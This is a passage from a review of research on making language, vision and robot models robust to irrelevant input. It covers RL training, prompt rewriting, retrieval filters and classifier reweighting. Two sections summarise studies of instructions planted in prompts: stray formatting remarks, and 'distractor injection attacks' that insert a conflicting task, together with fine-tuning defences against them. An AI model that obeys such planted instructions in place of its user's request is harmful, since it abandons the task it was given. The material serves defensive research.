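| Qwen3-30B | Hard | 50.3 | 50.9 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

The answer-only reward raised the mean in eight of nine cases, by an average of 3.3 points over all nine. It still left large losses, and Lee and colleagues list it among the methods that fail to ensure robustness. The rationale reward added another 2.3 points on average. The largest model gained only about 2 points from both rewards together.

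Some of these gains may have come from models getting better at the tasks rather than more robust to distractors, since training with both rewards also improved scores on clean inputs. The accuracy drop from clean to distracted inputs would separate the two effects, but the table of training results includes only distracted inputs.

Qwen3-4B's starting scores are also surprisingly low. On competition maths with random documents, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scores 60.0 in the main benchmark results, but in the training results Qwen3-4B starts at 18.7 and reaches 28.8 with both rewards. The two sets of results must use different versions of the model or different settings. Training clearly improved performance from the lower starting score, but it may not help as much from the higher one.

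The test questions were not in the training data, and a comparison of the texts showed little similarity between the two sets. But both sets use the same three kinds of distractor, and the researchers generated most of the hard ones in the same way. The three document-based tests are the best check on new material because they already had their own hard distractors. All three models improved on all three of these tests, by 1.7 to 22.2 points.

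### Larger models and stray instructions

Some text is distracting because it looks like an instruction. *The Curse of Helpfulness* tests this with tasks such as translating a passage that contains three leftover remarks, for example "Output as JSON". The model should translate the remarks with the rest of the passage instead of following them. An answer passes only if it completes the task, follows none of the remarks, and has the right format.

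Larger models did worse on this test. Without step-by-step reasoning, the average pass rate fell from 66.0% for the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% for the one with 235 billion. Reasoning lowered the pass rates of the standard Qwen3 models up to 32 billion parameters, but raised those of three mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Two of these three are larger than any of the standard models, so the results can't separate the effects of design and size.

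On NoisyBench, by contrast, larger Qwen3 models generally lost less accuracy to distractors, although the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions were almost equal. The two results are compatible, since a larger model may be both better at judging which facts matter to a question and more inclined to act on anything that resembles a request.

The researchers looked for a cause by measuring perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. They compared good answers with bad ones that followed the stray remarks. The perplexity of the bad answers was 2.24 times that of the good ones in the smallest model, but only 1.30 times in the 32-billion-parameter model. This suggests that following the remarks is a more natural response for larger models. But all the bad answers came from the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and larger models in the family may assign them higher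 probability simply because their writing style is similar.

Reinforcement learning recovered some of the lost robustness. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on 2,000 examples, with a reward equal to the share of five criteria that an answer met. In all of these examples, the instruction and the text were in the same message. The test also included two other layouts:

| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
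|---|---|---|
| Instruction and text in one message | 54.0 | 66.0 |
| Text first, instruction in a later message | 63.4 | 66.3 |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 60.0 | 75.5 |
| General instruction-following (IFEval) | 82.1 | 83.0 |

The largest gain, which the paper reports as 15.5%, is 15.5 percentage points, or 26% of the original pass rate. It occurred in a layout absent from training, so the model did not simply learn where to expect stray remarks. The model's score on general instructions did not change, which suggests that it had not learned to ignore instructions altogether. However, the same process produced the training and test examples from a library of just over 40 kinds of remark, so the results do not show how the model would handle new kinds. The researchers also trained only one fairly small model, and the problem is worst in much larger ones.

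### Fine-tuning against injected tasks

Supervised fine-tuning worked much better in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, where Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) inserted an unrelated task, such as a logic puzzle, together with an order that conflicted with the user's request. These are planted instructions rather than distractors, but defending against them also requires teaching a model to keep to the original question.

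Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four small reasoning models on about 5,100 good answers to prompts with injected tasks. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 1,500 pairs of good and bad answers, both alone and after fine-tuning. The results for Qwen3-8B, in percent, are typical of the pattern:

| Test | No injected task, before training | Injected task, before training | After DPO alone | After fine-tuning | After both |
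|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 84.0 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 55.8 | 57.8 |
| Maths | 94.4 | 28.3 | 27.7 | 75.5 | 76.0 |
| Following instructions | 85.0 | 37.1 | 35.4 | 46.0 | 46.8 |
| Using tools | 55.6 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 51.2 | 51.1 |
| Judging two answers | 71.2 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 54.1 | 57.3 |

Fine-tuning provided nearly all of the gain, which exceeded 50 points on two of the tests. DPO alone had almost no effect. Other models still had weaknesses after both kinds of training. DeepSeek-Llama-8B, for example, judged only 3.2% of answer pairs correctly, slightly fewer than before training.

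Different starting points may explain why these results seem to conflict with the failure of fine-tuning on NoisyBench. Qwen3-8B got almost every general knowledge question wrong because it followed the injected instruction, so learning to ignore it could restore many correct answers. The models on NoisyBench were still using much of their ability, so forgetting could reduce their accuracy more. The main results of Zhang and colleagues do not include the trained models' accuracy without injected tasks, so they cannot show whether the models forgot anything.

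The tests also resemble the training data, since both put the same categories of injected task in a block labelled "Hidden Instruction". A model could do well by ignoring whatever follows that label, much as models trained with AddSent learned to ignore the last sentence. A test without the label, or with a new kind of task, would show whether the model had learned more than this.

### Cost

Self-play costs more per problem because the model has to generate distractors and then attempt the problem again with each of them. The other methods avoid this step but need more preparation, such as reference texts or answers from stronger models:

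| Method | Training data | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Seirênes* | 6,853 maths problems for Qwen3-4B | 24 attempts and two hints per problem, instead of eight attempts |
| Li and colleagues | The reliably solved part of 7,500 maths problems | Corrupted steps, new attempts and repairs, all from the same model |
| Lee and colleagues | Sets of 4,500 to 4.5 million examples | Reference texts, and a large second model to judge each attempt |
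| *The Curse of Helpfulness* | 2,000 examples | Five criteria for each example |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5,100 answers and 1,500 pairs | Answers from three other models, with automatic and human review |

In *Seirênes*, one set of attempts took about 400 seconds with or without hints, so using two hints roughly triples the time spent on attempts. To check whether ordinary reinforcement learning could make better use of that time, the researchers compared self-play with ordinary training on either 8 or 24 clean attempts per problem, giving each method 40 hours on the same hardware. Self-play reached the highest accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition.

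The researchers reduced computation by setting aside any problem that the solver got right in every attempt, with and without hints. By step 206, this had removed 52% of the problems and, by their estimate, saved up to a third of the computing time. In a later check without hints, the model was right in 98.9% of its attempts at the removed problems. However, the solver had faced only the hints written before each problem was removed, and the hint writer continued to change.

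When Lee and colleagues trained the two smaller models, their method's judge used four of the eight graphics processors, leaving four to train the model. The rationale reward also requires a reference text for each question, which is easy to obtain when someone has already marked the relevant passage but harder for open-ended work with no agreed source.

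## Filtering out irrelevant input and the risk of discarding what matters

A developer can remove distractors before the model answers, or reduce their influence on the answer, instead of training the model to withstand them. Removal also works for models whose weights the developer cannot change. But it requires a way to identify which parts of the input are irrelevant, and a mistake can remove evidence needed for the answer.

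### Rewriting the prompt

In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) had a language model filter its own prompt. The model first receives the whole prompt, with an instruction to copy out only the useful part and state the question separately. It then answers from this new text, without the original.

They tested the method with Llama-2-70B-chat. In one problem, Megan has 5 pieces of candy, Mary has three times as many and then adds 10, and Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. The model included the books in its equation and answered 328. When it rewrote the problem before solving it, it left Max out and correctly answered that Mary has 25 pieces. On GSM-IC problems with an irrelevant sentence on the same topic, rewriting raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%.

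Another test used 200 trivia prompts in which a user tentatively suggests or rejects an answer:

| Text the model answers from | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Prompt with the user's opinion | 62.8 |
| The same, with an instruction to answer without bias | 71.7 |
| Original prompt and rewritten version together | 74.5 |
| Rewritten version only | 80.3 |
| Prompt that never contained an opinion | 82.0 |

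Keeping the original prompt protects against a bad rewrite, but it also keeps the distractor, which cost almost 6 points here.

The user's opinions sometimes helped. When the model was only instructed to answer without bias, it was right 92% of the time if the user suggested the correct answer and 38% of the time if the user suggested a wrong one. Rewriting the prompt brought accuracy in both cases close to the 82% for prompts without opinions, so it also removed the benefit of correct suggestions.

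A rewrite can also damage text it is meant to keep. Weston and Sukhbaatar noticed that weaker models sometimes cut off the end of a long passage when copying it, but did not measure how often.

### Selecting sentences from retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds documents and a language model answers from them. Many current filters sit between the two. Some write a summary, while others delete sentences and leave the rest unchanged. Chirkova, Formal and colleagues (2025), in *Provence*, built a small filter of the second kind:

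1. The filter reads the question together with one retrieved passage.
2. It gives each token a probability of being needed and marks those above a threshold.
3. It keeps a sentence if it has marked more than half of the sentence's tokens.
4. The language model receives the kept sentences in their original wording and order.

The filter can keep every sentence or none, whereas some earlier filters always kept a fixed number. Unlike a model that writes summaries, it can't make up facts. It took 25 seconds to process the documents for 50 questions, compared with 499 seconds for a filter that writes summaries.

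Chirkova and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer questions from passages and cite the sentences it used, then trained the filter with those citations as labels. The filter therefore learned to reproduce Llama-3-8B's citations, including its mistakes.

*BRIEF-Pro* (2025) instead defines relevance by its effect on the answer. For a question $x$ with correct answer $y$ and documents $D$, a sentence $p$ is unhelpful if removing it makes the correct answer more likely:

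$$\log P(y \mid x, D \setminus p) > \log P(y \mid x, D).$$

This test requires the correct answer, so it can be used to produce training data but not on questions whose answers are unknown. If it is applied to each sentence separately, it could also remove both of two sentences that state the same fact, because removing either one alone does little harm. *BRIEF-Pro* reduces this risk by pruning sentences iteratively, so that each test takes earlier deletions into account.

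A sentence's relevance can also depend on its neighbours. "She was born there" is useless without the sentence that names the place. Provence therefore processes whole passages, and *EnComp* (2026) similarly uses the full passage to estimate each sentence's contribution. But Provence processes each passage separately. Suppose the question is who is mayor of the city where a painter was born. The passage about the mayor may not mention the painter, so a filter that processes it alone has little basis for keeping it.

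### Answers that filters rescue and damage

Chirkova and colleagues report little or no loss of accuracy from their filter. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral*, tested it and several others on up to 20 language models, giving every model the same filtered text. The results varied with the questions. The table shows the average change in exact-match accuracy:

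| Questions | Filter | Models | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Written summary | 10 | +18.4 |
| HotpotQA | RECOMP, trained on HotpotQA | 20 | +7.4 |
| HotpotQA | EXIT | 20 | +1.7 |
| NQ-Open | EXIT | 8 | −1.9 |
| NQ-Open | Provence | 20 | −2.3 |
| NQ-Open | RECOMP | 20 | −2.7 |

MuSiQue and HotpotQA include irrelevant paragraphs by design, and these make up about 90% of the text in MuSiQue, so a filter has a lot to remove. The MuSiQue gain probably overstates the benefit of filtering, because the models without a filter were given only the first eight of up to twenty paragraphs, while the summary could use all of them.

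The averages combine large changes in both directions. On HotpotQA, RECOMP corrected a wrong answer in 19.1% of all cases. It also turned 35.7% of originally correct answers into wrong ones, or about 11.7% of all cases. Exact match counts a correct answer in different words as wrong, so not all of these losses mean that the filter deleted evidence. Panthi and Abdelfattah did not identify the causes.

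Filtering helped weaker models more. The model with the lowest accuracy on unfiltered HotpotQA gained 23.8 points from RECOMP, while the one with the highest lost 0.2. A stronger model may already ignore most of the irrelevant paragraphs, so it gains less from their removal, but filtering can still remove evidence it needs. The 20 models tested include GPT-4.1-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast but none of the strongest models of late 2026.

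### Extracting a robot's command

A spoken command often comes with remarks that have nothing to do with the task. Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa*, added such remarks to commands for five robot-control models in simulation. OpenVLA's success rate dropped the most, from 77.5% to 18.9% on one set of tasks, when the command included a random remark of seven to ten words. The paper describes its largest drop as 58%, but this is 58.6 percentage points, or 76% of the original success rate.

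One remedy was to give the command to Llama-3-8B with three examples of how to strip out irrelevant text, then pass its output to the robot model. The table shows the results for LLARP, a model that also moves around a simulated house. Its success rate with clean commands was 98.3%. The unfiltered figures are for text placed before the command.

| Added text | Example | Success, unfiltered (%) | Success, filtered (%) |
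|---|---|---|---|
| Linking word | "Although" | 97.5 | 98.3 |
| Short remark | "Inspired while cooking dinner" | 90.8 | 98.3 |
| Long remark | A sentence about cleaning the pantry | 60.7 | 98.3 |
| Description of an object | "Cup is a container for liquids" | 89.8 | 95.7 |
| Impossible command | "Bake a pie with peach slices" | 57.8 | 94.9 |
| Location of another object | "There's an apple on the TV stand" | 46.2 | 98.3 |

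Pugacheva, Moskalenko and colleagues reported in their 2025 preprint that filtering recovered up to 98.5% of the original performance. In the published version, they omit this figure and conclude that filtering works mainly against simple random remarks. That conclusion fits the results for the smaller filters. With filters of up to three billion parameters, LLARP's success rate was at most 79% when the added text gave another object's location. The eight-billion-parameter filter, whose results appear in both versions, did much better.

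The filter's performance also depends on the examples in its prompt. These covered short remarks, locations and impossible commands, all of which were also in the test. When Moskalenko and colleagues used only random remarks as examples, success with impossible commands fell from 94.9% to 77.6%, though it stayed about the same with the other types. Filters, like models trained on static distractors, can therefore work best on the kinds of irrelevant input they have already been shown.

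The filter sometimes deleted part of the command itself. It shortened "Find a lid on the right counter and bring it to the sofa" to "Bring it to the sofa", which omits the object the robot model was supposed to fetch. It also cut the first half of a clean command, "turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it". Such errors affected about 0.6% of the test data. But when people rephrased the commands, the filter removed potentially useful information from 5% of them. Filtering these rephrased commands changed success rates by only a few points, up in some cases and down in others.

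Words that look superfluous can also be necessary. In an example from *VagueBench* (2026), a robot agent correctly washed a cabbage when the command included "in the sink". Without those words, it chose a similar object, such as the faucet, instead of the sink. A person would consider the two commands equivalent, and a filter might likewise remove "in the sink" as redundant.

### Selecting part of an image

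A visual filter crops an image or blanks out everything except the relevant objects. Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, built one for a real robot arm that puts groceries in a bin. The input is an instruction and images from two cameras, one on the robot's base and one on its wrist. The filter works as follows:

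1. A segmentation model outlines every object in both images, and the program puts a number on each.
2. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, reads the instruction and picks the numbers of the target and the bin in the base camera's image.
3. The program cuts out the chosen objects, and Qwen3-VL uses these cutouts to find the same objects in the wrist camera's image.
4. A depth model estimates how far away each point is. The program blanks out everything except the chosen objects and passes their depth images to the robot-control model.

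Vo and colleagues trained control models with their filter, based on π0 and π0-FAST, on 2,000 demonstrations with only one object beside the bin. They trained four ordinary models on the same demonstrations without the filter, then ran each model 100 times with 0, 1, 4 and 7 irrelevant objects on the table. Without irrelevant objects, every model succeeded at least 80% of the time. With one, the filtered models stayed above 90%, and with seven they succeeded about 80% of the time. The ordinary models fell below 10% as objects were added.

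In another test, the table held one object and the instruction named a different one, so the robot should have picked up nothing. The filtered models were right about 95% of the time. The best ordinary model, π0.5, was right at most 40% of the time, and the others about 10–15%.

The training data help explain these failures. Each demonstration had a single object, which was always the one in the instruction, so a model could learn to pick up whatever was there without using the object's name. The comparison shows that a filter can make up for a lack of training data with cluttered tables or missing targets, but it does not include an ordinary model trained on such data, which might have done much better. The filter's success fits the earlier finding that PaliGemma could identify objects that π0, the control model built from it, got wrong. The filter leaves identification to a vision-language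 model that robot training has not changed.

Removing parts of the filter from the π0 version shows which ones mattered:

| Input to the control model | Success in clutter, familiar objects (%) | "Left", "middle" or "right" object (%) | Success in clutter, new objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | 5 | 20 | 11 |
| Chosen objects in colour, cameras handled separately | 71 | 37 | 57 |
| Chosen objects in colour, matched between cameras | 83 | 70 | 70 |
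| Chosen objects as depth, matched between cameras | 85 | 73 | 78 |

Blanking out the other objects produced most of the gain in cluttered scenes. Matching the two cameras' views mattered most for instructions about position, probably because the leftmost object on the table may not be leftmost in the wrist camera's image.

The filter tends to fail when objects are crowded together, because the segmentation model may merge two neighbours or the target may be partly hidden behind another object. In the base camera's image, the filter chooses objects only once, at the start, and then tracks them, so an early mistake can affect the whole run. Even if the wrist camera has a clear view, the control model still receives the base camera's faulty image.

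The filter also blanks out objects that the arm might hit. A jar that is irrelevant to what the robot should pick up can still be in the arm's way. Vo and colleagues leave obstacle avoidance to future work. With their optimisations, the filter made a run of the π0 version take 13% longer.

Highlighting the relevant objects avoids this loss because the rest of the scene stays visible. *Continuous Conditioning of VLAs with Augmenting EMG and Visual Task Descriptors* (2026) coloured the target green and the destination blue in simulated kitchens. With highlighting, the average success rate across eight cluttered tasks was 19.8%, compared with 11.3% for a model given a written description instead. But clutter still reduced performance, as the model with highlighting succeeded 32.3% of the time without it. As with System 2 Attention, keeping the whole input preserves the evidence but allows distractors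 to interfere.

### Reweighting what a classifier uses

Reweighting leaves the image whole and makes the classifier depend less on its irrelevant parts. Group-based training, which greatly improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in the study by Sagawa and colleagues, takes photographs with labels for both the object and the spurious feature. Each combination of the two labels is a group $g$, and training minimises the loss of the worst one:

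$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right].$$

The result is a classifier that needs no group labels or filter when in use.

Retraining only the last layer takes less compute. The developer trains a network in the usual way, then keeps the other layers fixed and retrains the last one on a smaller set of images in which the background does not predict the label. This can work if the network has already learned features of the bird but gives the background too much weight.

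The earlier example of a waterbird on land shows how. The bird's appearance favoured "waterbird" by 9 to 1, and the background favoured "landbird" by 19 to 1. A last layer that adds up the logarithms of these odds gets

$$\ln 9 - \ln 19 \approx -0.75,$$

and a negative total means "landbird". In the balanced images, the background favours neither label, so retraining moves its weight towards zero. The total becomes $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, which gives "waterbird" a probability of 90%.

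Retraining also has a cost. Suppose the bird's appearance, used alone, gives the right label 90% of the time. Because the background always outweighs it before retraining, the accuracies are:

| Last layer | Background matches the bird 95% of the time | Background matches half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 95% | 50% |
| After retraining | 90% | 90% |

The retrained classifier loses 5 points on images like those in the original training set, where the background was a useful clue, and gains 40 points on balanced images.

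Both methods require someone to know the spurious feature in advance. Group-based training requires a label for that feature on every training image, while last-layer retraining requires a balanced set, and building one usually takes some group labels. With two classes and ten spurious features that are each present or absent, there are $2 \times 2^{10} = 2{,}048$ groups. The 4,795 Waterbirds training images would average about two per group. Last-layer retraining also can't add a feature that the rest of the network never learned.

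Masking intrusion heads, described earlier, is a comparable method for language models. It needs no group labels, but finding the heads still requires prompts with and without irrelevant text.

### How small errors add up

A filter that deletes part of the input has to identify what matters before the model answers, which is the same problem that distractors pose for the model. The filter has the advantage of being able to keep anything that might matter, but if it deletes a necessary fact, the model can't recover that fact from the remaining text.

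Suppose a filter removes 90% of distractors and 3% of needed facts. If its errors are independent, the chance that it keeps all $k$ facts needed for an answer is $0.97^k$:

| Facts needed | Chance that all remain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.54 |

A filter that does little harm on questions about a single fact therefore removes something necessary from about a quarter of the questions that need ten facts. Real errors may cluster, for example when a filter drops a whole passage containing several of the facts. The chance of keeping all ten would then be higher than 0.74, but no higher than 0.97.

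Whether the filter is worth using also depends on how easily distractors mislead the model. Suppose the input has ten distractors, each with the same independent chance of causing an error, and that a missing fact always makes the answer wrong:

| Chance that each distractor causes an error | Accuracy without filter | With filter, one fact needed | With filter, ten facts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
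| 5% | 60% | 92% | 70% |
| 1% | 90% | 96% | 73% |

The filter helps the more distractible model both on questions that need one fact and on questions that need ten. It raises the more robust model's accuracy by 6 points on the one-fact questions but lowers it by 17 points on the ten-fact questions. A filter chosen for one model may therefore become harmful when the developer switches to a more robust one.

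A system can limit the damage by returning to the original text when filtering seems to have failed. In tests by Panthi and Abdelfattah, a version of RECOMP that could fall back on the unfiltered passages raised average accuracy on NQ-Open by 1.4 points, while the version without a fallback lowered it by 2.7. The two averages cover different sets of models, so the fallback may not explain the whole difference.

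### Excessive invariance and excessive sensitivity

Training for robustness can also make a model ignore things that matter. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues studied this in image classifiers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). Jia and Liang, working on text, called excessive invariance "overstability" and excessive sensitivity "oversensitivity".

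The conflict comes from measuring the size of a change by its pixels. A few strokes can turn a 3 into a 5, while a slight shift of the whole 3 changes many more pixels but leaves it a 3. Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the size of the smallest change that turns the image into another digit. A classifier that resists only changes smaller than $\varepsilon^*$ may still misclassify the shifted 3, but one that resists all changes up to some limit above $\varepsilon^*$ must give the new 5 the same label as the original 3.

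A better measure of similarity would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a perfect one is as hard as classifying the images in the first place. Under a perfect measure, an image would always be closer to every image of its own class than to any image of another class, so anyone who had the measure could classify a new image by comparing it with one labelled example of each class.

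To test the effect, they altered handwritten digits until most people gave them a new label. They then measured how often different networks agreed with the new labels:

| Change to the digit | Ordinary network (%) | Trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks (%) | Trained against $\ell_2$ attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 80 | 56 | 27 |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 33 | 0 | 5 |
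| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 51 | 16 | 19 |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so these are large changes. Another network was mathematically proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits even if an attacker changed pixel values by up to 0.4. On 50 digits that one of the researchers edited by hand within this limit, its labels matched people's only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it assumed that no change of this size could turn one digit into another.

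Training with slightly rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, though networks trained against large attacks still did worse than an ordinary network. Tramèr and colleagues tested only digits because networks could not yet resist such large changes to photographs.

Like the conflict between attacks that Tramèr and Boneh proved, this trade-off is avoidable in principle for distractors. It returns when training or filtering relies on a proxy for irrelevance, such as a sentence's resemblance to the question, that useful text also shares. For example, the models that Si and colleagues trained on distractors apparently learned to reject sentences resembling the question even when those sentences contained the correct answer.

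Changes inside a model can cause a similar loss. When Kukreja and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole layers of attention heads, they also removed much of the gain from helpful context. Masking a few selected intrusion heads did far less harm.
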